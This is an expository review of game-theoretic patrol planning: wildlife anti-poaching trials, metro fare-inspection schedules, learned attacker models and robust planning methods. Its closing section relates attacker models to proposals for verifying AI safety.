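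| | Medium | 34 | 7 (21%) | 2.5 |
| | Low | 13 | 1 (8%) | 3.5 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 42 | 14 (33%) | 2.5 |
| | Medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 2.8 |
| | Low | 36 | 0 | 2.3 |

In the second Srepok trial, in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and in none of the low-risk ones.

Xu and colleagues report p ≈ 0.01 for Murchison Falls, but that figure pools the two trials there. The same test on the first trial alone gives p ≈ 0.7. Rangers in that trial also covered about three times as much ground in each high-risk cell as in each low-risk one, which alone could explain the gap between 33% and 20%. If rangers spot poaching at the rate assumed for the imaginary cells A and B in the previous section, correcting for effort reverses the order in the first trial, making high-risk cells the least used by poachers. The same correction does not change the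 order in the second trial.

The Srepok results are the most convincing, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.007. In the first trial, rangers put nearly equal effort into all three groups, so differences in searching cannot explain the result. The p-values probably still overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if each cell were independent. Neighbouring cells in a block may contain snares set by the same poacher, and each group had only five blocks.

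During the first month in Srepok, rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in an ordinary month. This is the most striking number from any of the trials, but one of the least useful for judging the model. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month but in only 19 cells of the test blocks over two months, so many of the finds evidently came from elsewhere in the park. The month also fell in the dry season, when rangers can reach more of the park.

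The Murchison Falls rangers spent more effort in the areas the model had labelled high-risk, without knowing the labels. Xu and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the model's predictions match expert knowledge. It is unclear how much the model adds to that knowledge, though, because none of the trials compared the areas it selected with areas the rangers had picked themselves. The trials also gave rangers places to visit, not routes. Xu and colleagues estimate that planning routes with more caution about uncertain predictions would raise snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated that figure from historical data.

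More than 800 protected areas in 55 countries then logged their patrols in SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), and Xu and colleagues planned to build PAWS into SMART within a year. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes PAWS making its predictions from SMART records after several years of field tests.

Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers can confidently spend less time in the low-risk areas. Rangers found nothing in 36 low-risk cells, but that result is consistent with as many as 8% of such cells having signs that rangers could have found. More importantly, once rangers stop going there, the park will have no records to show whether poachers have moved in. The trials avoided this risk because rangers visited all three kinds of area, which a park that follows the forecast will not do.

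### What a snare count leaves open

Ecologists at the University of York, working with the same Ugandan authorities, had tested a different way of using ranger records in Queen Elizabeth park. *Poaching patrol* (2016) has a headline about decreasing illegal activities, but it reports that rangers became better at detecting them. Gholami and colleagues describe the result as a significant increase in detections in two of the three chosen areas. This work was separate from PAWS, although several people from the Ugandan authorities and the Wildlife Conservation Society worked on both. The trial supports the idea that ranger records can guide patrols, but an increase in detections does not show that poaching fell.

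Suppose one area contains 50 snares and the area next to it contains 10. Rangers who divide their time evenly find a fifth of the snares in each, 12 in all, and leave 48. If they instead follow a correct forecast and spend all their time in the first area, they find two-fifths of the snares there, or 20, which is two-thirds more.

By the following month, the poachers have noticed. They might move 25 snares from the first area to the second, or they might stop setting those 25. Rangers find 10 snares in the first area either way, but 50 snares remain if the poachers moved them, which is worse than before the forecast, and 25 remain if they stopped setting them. The rangers could tell these cases apart only by continuing to search the second area.

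The comparisons of high-risk and low-risk areas in Uganda and Cambodia show where snares were when rangers searched. They can support the predictions, but they don't show how the patrols affected the number of snares or where poachers set them next. To test the patrol plan, researchers would have to assign it to some areas and the usual patrols to others, then measure poaching in both, and in the surrounding areas, with equal search effort.

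What patrols find is even weaker evidence of whether poachers are boundedly rational. A poacher who always chose the best spot and one who often erred would both set more snares where animals were plentiful and access was easy. Showing that a poacher made a mistake would require knowing what each spot was worth to him. The learned models do not estimate that, and an apparent error might only reflect a path or a buyer missing from the map. A better test would change patrols in randomly chosen areas and compare the poachers' response with the predictions of a model that assumes perfect rationality and a model such as SUQR.

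### Looking for a response in old records

Lacking such an experiment, researchers have looked for deterrence in past patrols. Deterrence matters because patrols rarely stop poachers directly. *Game Theory on the Ground*, by Xu, Perrault and colleagues, cites an estimate that rangers remove about 10% of snares. In Queen Elizabeth park from 2010 to 2016, rangers saw poachers in person 111 times, and 54 of those sightings led to an arrest or a fine. If patrols are worth their cost, much of the benefit must come from deterring poaching. Earlier studies had mostly failed to find this effect. One, for example, found it in only one of four protected areas.

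Xu, Perrault and colleagues used records from 2010 to 2016 in Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. For each square kilometre i they fitted

log-odds of finding poaching = a_i + β × (current patrol effort) + γ × (past patrol effort)

a_i represents all the lasting features that make the cell attractive to poachers. β accounts for rangers finding more when they walk more, and a negative γ suggests that past patrols deter poachers. Including β improved on some earlier work, which had compared finds before and after a change in patrols without allowing for the change in searching.

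The estimates of γ were negative in every version. In Queen Elizabeth park, a large increase in patrolling (one standard deviation) lowered the odds of a find in the next three months by about 7%. With yearly data, the reduction was 26%. It rose to 40% when the researchers replaced past effort with past finds in the yearly data, and they concluded that poachers respond more to losing snares than to rangers walking by. Past finds in neighbouring cells raised the odds, which the researchers took as evidence that poachers move to nearby cells.

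Deterrence is only one possible reason for a negative γ. Rangers who search a cell thoroughly remove its old snares, so there are fewer left to find the next time even if poachers set new ones at the same rate. The estimate based on past finds can also be negative without deterrence, because an unusually bad year in a cell makes its other years look good compared with the cell's average. This distortion is worst when there are few periods for each cell, and the largest estimates did come from the yearly data.

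The evidence for displacement is even weaker, because the neighbouring-cell measure counted past finds of poaching rather than past patrols. A gang moving across a district would produce the same pattern even if rangers had never deterred it.

With yearly data, the published estimate of γ is −0.306 in both parks, and β is 2.159 in both. Several other rows also match almost exactly. Two parks that differ in terrain and in how much poaching rangers find are unlikely to give the same estimates to three decimal places, so the table may contain an error, and the second park's results should not count as confirmation of the first's. Xu, Perrault and colleagues also give no standard errors. The negative sign of γ is plausible and agrees with what CAPTURE's designers had found, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

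### Ticket checks on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion is easier to study than poaching because offenders are numerous and inspectors meet them every day. In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) designed randomised schedules for ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro that were simple enough for officers to follow. The county sheriff's department began trials of the schedules.

The first patrol schedules failed in use because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), written by members of the same research programme. An officer who missed one train could no longer follow the rest of the schedule. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed schedule with a Markov decision process, a model that gives a next step for any place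 and time the officer might end up in.

Over 21 days in 2013, the sheriff's department compared the new game-theoretic schedules with random ones that officers could adapt to what they knew of conditions that day. The game-theoretic schedules produced significantly more captures, warnings and citations. This was a more direct test of a plan than any of the wildlife trials, because inspectors used both kinds of schedule on the same rail system and the researchers could count the results. It was also a harder test than the Coast Guard's comparison of PROTECT with its old hand-made schedules, because the alternative was already random.

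However, TRUSTS aimed to deter fare evasion, and the number of captures is a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose a ticket costs $1.50 and the fine is $100. A rider who knows the odds and wants only to save money buys a ticket whenever the chance of a fine is above 1.5%. If inspections pushed the chance above that level on every trip, all such riders would pay and the inspectors would catch none of them. More captures are therefore evidence that the schedules put officers where the evaders were, but little evidence of whether evaders responded. Three weeks was also probably too short for most riders to notice a change.

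A longer record from another city's light rail casts doubt on how closely such offenders follow the odds. *Deterrence and fare evasion* (2010) covers 163 weeks in which the risk of a ticket check fell by a factor of nearly four, after the city moved some security staff to buses in 2005. From early 2007 the staff fined more of the people they caught. By the end, an evader who was checked was 15 times as likely to be fined, and an evader's chance of a fine on any given trip was nearly four times what it had been at the start. The weekly evasion rate showed no clear trend, either while checks were becoming rarer or after fines became common. The city did not publicise the new fines policy, so many riders may never have learned of it. But planners of Stackelberg games rely on attackers to learn the odds by watching, and these riders had more than three years to do so.

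## 2015–2026: Patrol plans that allow for errors in a learned model

Researchers who fitted attacker models to data usually planned patrols with the model that predicted attacks best, which assumes that a more accurate model also gives a better plan. Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *Beware the Soothsayer* by measuring how often a model's accuracy correlated strongly with the defender's result when people played against its plan.

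In the earlier web games, where players attacked one of several gates, a model's accuracy was strongly linked to how well the patrol plans based on it did. The researchers then ran experiments on network games, in which the attacker picks a route to a target and is caught if a guard is on any link of the route. Each player faced 15 networks and earned $1.50 plus one cent per point. The models ranged from perfect rationality through quantal response and SUQR to versions of SUQR that also weigh features of the route, such as its length. Although the researchers collected enough data for each model's accuracy to level off, accuracy was a very poor guide to how well the plans did.

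Ford and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size and found that a model's prediction accuracy was a better guide to how well its patrol plan performed when the training set had given attackers more choice. This relationship tended to be weak in networks with few intermediate stops and few links out of the starting points.

### A perfect fit and a bad plan

In the two-target game, a model can fit the data exactly and still mislead the planner. Suppose again that 100 people play at x = 0.5 and 80 of them attack target 1. Quantal response with λ = 0.69 predicts this split. So does a model in which attackers ignore guards and 80% of them prefer target 1.

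A defender who believes the second model expects an average result of

0.8 × −5(1 − x) + 0.2 × −10x = −4 + 2x

so she moves the guard to target 1 permanently and expects to lose 2. If the attackers in fact follow quantal response, target 1 is now worth −2 to them and target 2 is worth 4. They choose target 2 about 64 times in 65, and she loses 9.85. Under the old plan she was losing 3. The right model would have told her to make only a small change, to x ≈ 0.47.

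Another thousand attacks would not have distinguished the two models if the guard had stayed at x = 0.5, because their predictions differ only for other plans. The five-round poaching game had the same problem after its first round, when every player had faced the same plan.

### How many attacks a planner needs

In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) worked out how much data a planner needs and what she gains from it, using a standard framework from learning theory called PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. Each time an attacker hits a target, the model's penalty is −log(the probability it gave that target), so a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61. The planner wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that the learned model's average penalty on future attacks is within α of the best in its family.

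The number of attacks she needs depends on how flexible the family is. With T targets, and leaving out constant factors, it grows as follows:

Standard SUQR: (1/α²) × (log(1/δ) + log(T/α))

SUQR with a separate constant for each target: (1/α²) × (log(1/δ) + T × log(T/α))

Any response that changes smoothly with coverage: (1/α²) × (log(1/δ) + T^(T+1)/α^T)

With ten targets and α = 0.1, the last term in the brackets is about 5 for the first family, 46 for the second and 10²¹ for the third. The omitted constants are large, so the formulas are more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for estimating how many attacks to collect. They are also upper limits, and a flexible model may do well with far less data.

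Sinha and colleagues fitted all three families of models to 655 attacks that rangers recorded in 2012 across 2,423 cells of Queen Elizabeth park. The error in the predicted number of attacks per cell was 2.15 for the flexible model, 2.47 for SUQR with separate constants and 2.9 for standard SUQR. In a web experiment with only 16 patrol plans and about 40 attacks on each, the flexible model did worse than SUQR. The researchers suggest that real poachers behave in more complicated ways than web players, though the flexible model may also have been fitting patterns in where rangers searched.

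The theory implies that error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of attacks, and the researchers report a close match. But on the simpler task of predicting whether each cell had any attack, four times as much data cut the error only from 2.81 to 1.8, while strict proportionality would have cut it to about 1.4. Some of the error probably comes from unrecorded snares and uncertain patrol data, which more records of the same kind would not fix.

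An accurate model gives a guarantee about patrols only under further conditions. The data must include enough plans close to the best possible one, and enough close to the one that the planner eventually computes. If "close" means within a distance ε, and no payoff is larger than 1 in size, her result falls short of the best possible by at most

(K + 1) × ε + 6 × K̂ × ε + 2√2 × Δ, where Δ = (α + ε\*)^(1/3)

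K and K̂ measure how strongly the real and modelled attackers, respectively, react to a change in the patrol plan, and ε\* measures how far the best model in the family is from the real attacker's behaviour. Collecting data on more attacks reduces α but not ε\*.

The cube root makes the guarantee weak. To reduce the last term to 0.1, α and ε\* together must be about 0.00004. An α of 1.8, the error in the Ugandan test with all the data, makes Δ greater than 1 and the guarantee meaningless. The conditions are more useful as practical advice, because they suggest that a defender learns more from a moderate number of attacks on many different plans than from many attacks on a few.

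### What mistakes reveal about payoffs

A defender who varies her patrols to learn about attackers may have to use some poor ones. In *Three Strategies to Success*, Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) raised this objection to methods that learn by experiment, and showed that in a security game three sufficiently different plans can be enough to learn from. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to Stackelberg games in general and found that an attacker who makes mistakes reveals more about his payoffs than one who never does.

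Quantal response has a property that makes this easy to see. In the two-target game,

log(share attacking target 1 / share attacking target 2) = λ(U_1 − U_2) = λ(10 − 16x)

which is a straight line in x. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the defender doesn't know the payoffs. At x = 0.5, about 73% of attackers choose target 1, and the logarithm is 1. At x = 0.3, about 93% do, and it is 2.6. The line through these two points is 5 − 8x, which reaches zero at x = 0.625. Two plans have told her where the attacker is indifferent and how strongly he prefers one target on either side of that point.

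A perfectly rational attacker would have hit target 1 every time under both plans, so the defender would know only that the point of indifference lies above 0.5. She would have to keep trying plans to locate it, and she would still not know how much he gains on either side. With many targets, the search becomes much longer. Wu and colleagues cite earlier methods for rational attackers in which the number of observations needed may grow exponentially with the size of the game.

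Against a quantal-response attacker, a defender with m possible postings needs only m different plans, however many choices he has, if she can see his exact probabilities. If she sees only individual attacks, the number she needs grows roughly as

m × log(m × n) / (ρ × ε²)

where n is the number of choices he has, ε is the error she will accept in his payoffs, and ρ depends on how rational he is. For a typical error-prone attacker, ρ is of the order of 1/n. The method works badly if he hardly ever errs. With λ = 4 and x = 0.3, he attacks target 2 about once in a billion attempts, and she would wait a long time for the information.

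Wu and colleagues also show why a defender should care about a choice that no rational attacker would make. In their example, the attacker always gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other. If he takes the better action, the defender gets 0.9 from her first posting and 1.1 from her second, so against a rational attacker she should always use the second. But if he takes the worse action, she gets 100 from the first posting and −99 from the second. At λ = 7.6, a value the researchers take from earlier experiments with payoffs between 0 and 1, he takes the worse action about 32% of the time, so she averages about 32 from the first posting and about −31 from the second.

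The method assumes that λ is known. In the two-target game, the defender can recover only λ multiplied by the payoffs, but this is enough to predict what a quantal-response attacker will do. The method also requires attackers to respond honestly to each plan.

Attackers who know that the defender is learning may mislead her by imitating a different type of attacker, as *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can always compute the best, or nearly the best, fake payoffs for this purpose. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) proposed that the defender commit in advance to how she will use what she learns, which significantly reduced the damage in simulated games.

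### Training a model on the plan it produces

Accuracy can also be misleading because it counts all errors equally, while a planner cares only about errors that change her plan. Suppose rangers can guard either cell A, which has 10 animals, or cell B, which has 100, and poachers who find a cell unguarded kill every animal in it.

| | Chance of attack, A | Chance of attack, B | Expected loss if unguarded, A | Expected loss if unguarded, B | Cell the rangers guard | True expected loss |
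|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 10% | 5 | 10 | B | 5 |
| Model 1 | 50% | 4% | 5 | 4 | A | 10 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 10 | B | 5 |

Model 1 is off by 6 percentage points in one cell, and Model 2 is off by 30. Model 1 is more accurate by any ordinary measure, but planning patrols with it sends the rangers to the wrong place.

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) proposes training the attacker model to improve the patrol plan. Planners usually fit the most accurate model they can and then optimise the plan against it. The game-focused approach instead adjusts the model to maximise a stand-in for the defender's expected utility. It is meant for a defender who has seen attacks on a limited set of targets and has to protect new ones with different features. Data are scarce in that situation and a simple model cannot be accurate everywhere,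 so it helps if the model is accurate where the plan depends on it.

The defender's actual result would be awkward to use for training, because a program that learns by small adjustments needs a quantity that changes gradually. Raising Model 1's forecast for cell B from 4% to 4.5% changes nothing, since the rangers still go to A, but at 5% the plan switches all at once.

This kind of training still requires varied data. To evaluate an untried plan, the planner has to estimate how attackers would respond to it, and a defender who has only ever used x = 0.5 has no evidence about x = 1. A model trained for one decision may also work badly for another. Model 2 gives the right answer for one patrol, but a park that used it to decide whether to hire more rangers for cell A would overestimate the danger there.

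### Minimising regret

A planner who expects errors in a learned model can state how large they might be and choose a patrol plan that works reasonably well across that range. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) does this for poaching, with a model whose parameters may lie anywhere within given intervals. It judges a plan by its regret, the gap between the defender's result and the best result she could have achieved knowing the true parameters.

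The port example from PROTECT's design shows how regret differs from a simple worst case. The defender thinks λ might be 0.5, 1.5 or 4, and considers the best plan for each value. The middle columns show the defender's regret against each attacker.

| Plan | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 4 | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≈ 0.445 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −3.10 |
| x ≈ 0.515 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −3.22 |
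| x ≈ 0.565 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.40 | −3.50 |

A planner who considers only the worst result picks the first plan. Compared with the second plan, it loses 0.12 less against an attacker with λ = 0.5 but half a point more against a sharper one. Every plan loses at least 3.10 against the λ = 0.5 attacker. Regret leaves out such unavoidable losses, so it favours the second plan. If she can choose any x, x ≈ 0.52 minimizes her largest regret against these three attackers, keeping her within about 0.15 of the best possible result against each.

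Regret is harder to compute than a worst case, because the planner has to know how well the best plan would do against each attacker she considers. She therefore can't put regret into the payoffs and reuse a method that finds maximin plans. The 2021 method instead uses double oracle. The program keeps short lists of patrol policies and possible attackers and solves the game between them. It then adds the policy that does best against the current mix of attackers, and the attacker who causes the most regret under the current mix of policies. It repeats these steps until neither addition makes a difference.

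Earlier regret methods for security games chose a single action. This method chooses policies, which are rules for what to do as conditions in the park change. It finds them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulation. The quality of the plan depends on the intervals, which may exclude the true attacker if they are too narrow and make the plan guard against attackers who don't exist if they are too wide.

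### The worst case near a forecast

Intervals don't distinguish between the values inside them, even when the data make some much more plausible than others. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) instead forecasts a probability distribution over possible attacks, then looks for the patrol plan that does best against the worst distribution within a set distance of that forecast.

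The forecast comes from a diffusion model, a type of model also used to generate images. During training, the program adds random noise to past records of snares in steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, producing a plausible map of snares. Repeating this gives many different maps. The network also uses features such as last month's patrols, elevation, land cover and distance to the park boundary.

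On real poaching data, the mean squared error of the forecasts was 24.40 for linear regression, 24.21 for a Gaussian process (a standard method for smooth predictions with uncertainty estimates) and 23.46 for the diffusion model, about 4% lower than for linear regression. However, mean squared error measures only the accuracy of the average forecast, and the main reason to use a diffusion model is that it can describe the spread of possible attacks. Ford and colleagues also found that accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the patrol plan.

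The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different a distribution q is from a forecast p:

D(q, p) = sum over all outcomes of q × log(q / p)

It is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows quickly when q gives a substantial probability to something that p treats as nearly impossible. The planner sets a radius and allows any q within it.

In the two-target game, take the quantal-response plan for λ = 1, where x = 0.49. The forecast is that 10.3% of attackers hit target 2, which costs the defender 4.9, while the rest hit target 1, which costs her 2.55. Her average result is −2.79. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution allowed raises the share for target 2 to about 26.2%, since

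0.262 × log(0.262 / 0.103) + 0.738 × log(0.738 / 0.897) ≈ 0.1

Her guaranteed result is then −2.55 × 0.738 − 4.9 × 0.262, or about −3.17. She can do better by planning for forecast errors from the start. If the forecast for each plan comes from λ = 1 and the radius stays at 0.1, the best choice is x ≈ 0.44, which guarantees about −3.07. If the forecast is right, this plan gives −2.88, less than a tenth of a point worse than the best plan that ignores forecast errors.

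The protection depends heavily on the forecast at the centre. Suppose the defender keeps x = 0.49 but wrongly estimates λ as 4. The forecast then gives target 2 a probability of about 0.02%, and with the same radius the worst case is only 2.5%. If λ is really 1, attackers hit target 2 about 10% of the time, far more than she prepared for. A robust plan built around an overconfident model can therefore be overconfident too. The planner also has to choose the radius by judgement, much as she did ε for COBRA and β for MATCH.

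The 2025 method also assumes that poachers react to patrols with a delay. Its forecast depends on last month's patrols, not on the plan the defender is about to choose. If poachers respond within the month, the radius has to cover their response as well as forecast errors.

Solving the problem took a new version of double oracle, because the usual one builds up a list of single outcomes, and the divergence between a finite list and a continuous forecast is not well defined. The new version treats each permitted distribution as one move by an imaginary opponent, who can randomise over distributions. The program samples from the worst distribution against a given patrol plan, which an exact formula gives by reweighting the forecast. The paper proves that, with high probability, the procedure comes as close as desired to the solution. It also reports good results on synthetic and real poaching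 data, but planning tests on past records have to simulate how poachers would respond to patrols that nobody carried out.

### Planning for mistakes as insurance

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender should plan for a quantal-response attacker even if she doubts that real attackers follow the formula. Such a plan protects her mainly against the equilibrium plan's reliance on ties.

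They prove how much the equilibrium calculation overstates the defender's result against a quantal-response attacker as λ grows without limit. Because he splits ties evenly, the overstatement is

(best D_i among the tied targets) − (average D_i among the tied targets)

In the two-target game this is −1.875 − (−4.06), or about 2.19.

The usual remedy of changing the plan slightly to break the tie is not enough against an attacker who errs. For him to choose target 1 nine times out of ten, target 1 must be worth about 2.2/λ more to him than target 2. At λ = 1 this requires lowering x to about 0.49, while at λ = 100 a change of about 0.001 is enough. The defender's best result against a quantal-response attacker approaches the equilibrium value as λ grows, provided the tie can be broken, but the plan that achieves that result is not the equilibrium plan.

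The defender's best result doesn't improve steadily with λ, and it can be worst against a moderately rational attacker. In one of Rahman and colleagues' games, it was −47.34 at λ = 0.1, −51.19 at λ = 0.5 and close to −48.94 against a nearly perfectly rational attacker. In the two-target game, the defender can hold her average loss to 2.5 against an attacker who picks a target at random and 1.875 against a perfectly rational one who breaks ties in her favor, but she loses about 3.33 when λ is around 0.15.

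The researchers tested the idea on simulated computer networks, where the defender places a decoy at random and the attacker picks a machine to break into. They built networks of 8 and 16 machines from eight real software vulnerabilities and scored the vulnerabilities under two versions of the standard severity scale, which made four games. In each game they tried six values of λ for the defender to assume and six for the attacker to have. The quantal-response plan beat the equilibrium plan in all 144 combinations, even when the defender's λ was badly wrong.

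In the main game, with 16 machines and the newer scale, the robust plan beat the equilibrium plan by only 0.03 to 0.49 points, with both scoring about −77. The two plans were almost the same, and the equilibrium plan lost only about half a point to a tie among five machines because the defender's losses from their capture were similar. With the older scale, nine machines tied, and the defender's losses ranged from 63 to 92 points. The equilibrium plan was expected to score −63 but scored about −80. The benefit of the robust plan therefore ranges from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on how much the defender's losses differ among the tied targets.

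A separate test varied five features of the 16-machine game, such as the reward for trapping an attacker, over 25 configurations. The quantal-response plan won in all 25, with gains of 46% to 175%. These gains are hard to reconcile with a margin of well under 1% in the main game. Rahman and colleagues say the payoffs in the separate test were rebuilt and rescaled for each configuration, so its utilities can be compared only within a configuration.

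These percentages also depend on where the payoff scale has its zero, which is arbitrary, so the consistency of the 25 wins is better evidence than their size. In the two-target game with λ = 1, switching from the equilibrium plan to the quantal-response plan raises the defender's average payoff from −4.06 to −2.79, a gain of 31%. If she adds 5 to all her payoffs, which changes nothing about the game, the same switch raises her average from 0.94 to 2.21, a gain of about 135%.

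In the most informative test, the researchers tried a fixed plan, computed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers who don't follow quantal response. It beat the equilibrium plan against 12 of them, including attackers with a different kind of random error. Its largest gain, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picks whichever near-best target hurts the defender most. It did worse than the equilibrium plan, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four attackers who always or mostly chose a single target that suited the equilibrium plan. The two plans effectively tied against the other two attackers. The comparison did not include MATCH, which limits the damage when attackers choose near-best targets.

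The attackers were all simulated, attacked once each, and did not learn. Both networks were built from the same eight vulnerabilities, and the plausible range for λ came from people playing physical-security games. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge these limits and stress that the margins were modest. A test with human attackers could show whether people choose between equally attractive options as evenly as the formula predicts.

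Simulated games can also overstate how well a defender would do. Many comparisons of patrol algorithms use randomly drawn payoffs, and *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) proved that such games are unrealistically easy. If a defender has 99 possible actions and all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1, her best fixed action gives her 0.99 on average, so she hardly needs to randomise. In random security games with many targets, a single guard is enough to keep her expected loss close to zero. *GUARD* instead offers games built from public data, including the population and infrastructure of New York and the movements of six elephants in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon.

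### Attackers who spread their risk

Some of what looks like error may be caution. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, models players who dislike uncertain results. Conditions such as weather or animal movements are unknown when they choose, so each choice gives a range of possible rewards. One way to value such a range, called entropic utility, is

−(1/θ) × log(sum over all conditions of p × exp(−θ × reward))

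where p is the probability of each condition and a larger θ means a stronger dislike of bad outcomes. A poacher who gets 1 in wet weather and 0 in dry weather, with equal probability, values this at 0.28 if θ is 2, although the average is 0.5.

Suppose a second site gives the poacher 1 in dry weather and 0 in wet. Each site alone is worth 0.28 to him, but dividing his snares equally between them gives him 0.5 in any weather, so he strictly prefers to divide them. An analyst who saw his snares at both sites might attribute the pattern to random error and fit a λ to it, even though he had made no mistake.

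Entropic utility is closely related to the diffusion-model method. It equals the minimum, over alternative distributions of conditions, of the average reward plus 1/θ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the alternative from the original distribution. A cautious player thus acts as if conditions might be worse than forecast. Entropic utility adds a penalty for departing from the forecast, while the 2025 method sets a fixed limit on the departure.

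Sinha shows that the standard justification for assuming favourable tie-breaking can fail when players are risk-averse, as it can when patrols have to be scheduled together. He gives two conditions under which the justification holds, and proves that finding even an approximately best plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large games. In experiments with the Lobéké data, more cautious attackers spread their attacks over more targets, and the defender could do better by accounting for risk aversion than by ignoring it.

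The data describe where elephants went, so the experiments can't show how cautious real poachers are. The model also averages over the attacker's random choice of targets before accounting for his caution. This suits a poacher with fifty snares, who gets the average result. But a terrorist with one bomb still faces the full risk if he picks his target at random, so caution gives him no reason to randomise.

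## What the security record implies for adversary models in AI safety verification

A planner who schedules patrols needs a model of how attackers will behave, and so does anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe to use among people, some of whom may want to misuse it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for AI systems that could do serious harm. A developer would first write a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a world model, which describes what the system's outputs lead to. A program called a verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

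For a self-driving car, one of their examples, the specification is a set of driving rules, and the world model covers the roads, the weather, the car's other components and the people around it. They want proofs because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

The world model has to cover everything that bears on the specification, including human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against every one. Choosing this set resembles a patrol planner's choice of attacker model. If the set contains every behaviour, the verifier checks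 the plan against a worst-case attacker. If it contains only one fitted model, the proof is only as reliable as that model.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave. The patrol games are small enough to show how reliable the assumptions about attackers are.

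### Two guarantees for the same two targets

In the two-target game, the maximin plan, x = 1/3, loses 3.33 against any attacker. The plan x ≈ 0.49 is best against a quantal-response attacker with λ = 1, but its result depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | Average loss, x = 1/3 | Average loss, x ≈ 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 3.33 | 2.55 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
| Chooses at random | 3.33 | 3.73 |
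| Worst case | 3.33 | 4.90 |

Under the second plan, the attacker who never errs does the least harm, because he prefers the target that matters less to the defender. She loses nearly 1.2 points more against an attacker who picks at random.

A proof for x ≈ 0.49 therefore needs an assumption about behaviour, but a fairly weak one is enough. If attackers hit target 2 exactly a third of the time, every plan in this game loses 3.33 on average. With x at 0.49, the defender loses less than that whenever the share is lower, which for a quantal-response attacker means any λ above about 0.32. She doesn't need to know λ, only that at most a third of attacks will fall on target 2, which she can check by counting attacks.

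Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar check, which monitors a system while it runs and hands over to a simpler backup if events contradict the world model. Here the backup could be the maximin plan, and the defender might switch to it if three of the first five attacks hit target 2. If λ is 1, she would switch by mistake less than 1% of the time. If attackers are choosing at random, she has an even chance of switching within five attacks. This is useful in a wildlife park, where five snares may turn up in a week, but an airport might wait decades for five attacks.

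Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic replied beneath her post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed" but a weaker one to the method, because a proof that holds only while attackers behave in a stated way gives the monitor a specific condition to check.

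### When a guarantee is too cautious to use

The same critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone can build a world model broad enough to be safe and still prove something useful with it. This worry looks exaggerated in the two-target game, where a defender who plans for every attacker gives up only about a point and a half against a perfectly rational one. The loss can be far larger if the game contains a rare disaster.

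Suppose there is a third target. If it is attacked while unguarded, the defender loses 20 and the attacker gains nothing. If it is attacked while guarded, the defender loses nothing and the attacker loses 2. With one guard for all three targets, the maximin plan guards target 3 two-thirds of the time and target 2 the rest, and never guards target 1. The defender's worst-case loss doubles to 6.67. A perfectly rational attacker would ignore target 3 and attack target 1 every time, so the defender would lose 5, compared with 1.875 under the equilibrium plan.

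Now suppose the defender loses 1,000 if target 3 is attacked while unguarded. The maximin plan keeps the guard there 99% of the time and guarantees an expected loss of no more than 9.90. Keeping the guard there permanently would guarantee a loss of no more than 10, so the maximin plan improves the guarantee by only 0.10.

A behavioural model does not solve the defender's problem. If she leaves target 3 unguarded and splits the guard as before, with x at 0.49, a quantal-response attacker with λ = 1 hits target 3 about 4% of the time, which reduces her average payoff by 39 points. With λ = 4, he hits it about four times in a million, which reduces her average payoff by 0.004. Experts found both values of λ plausible for Boston harbour, and her decision depends entirely on which is right.

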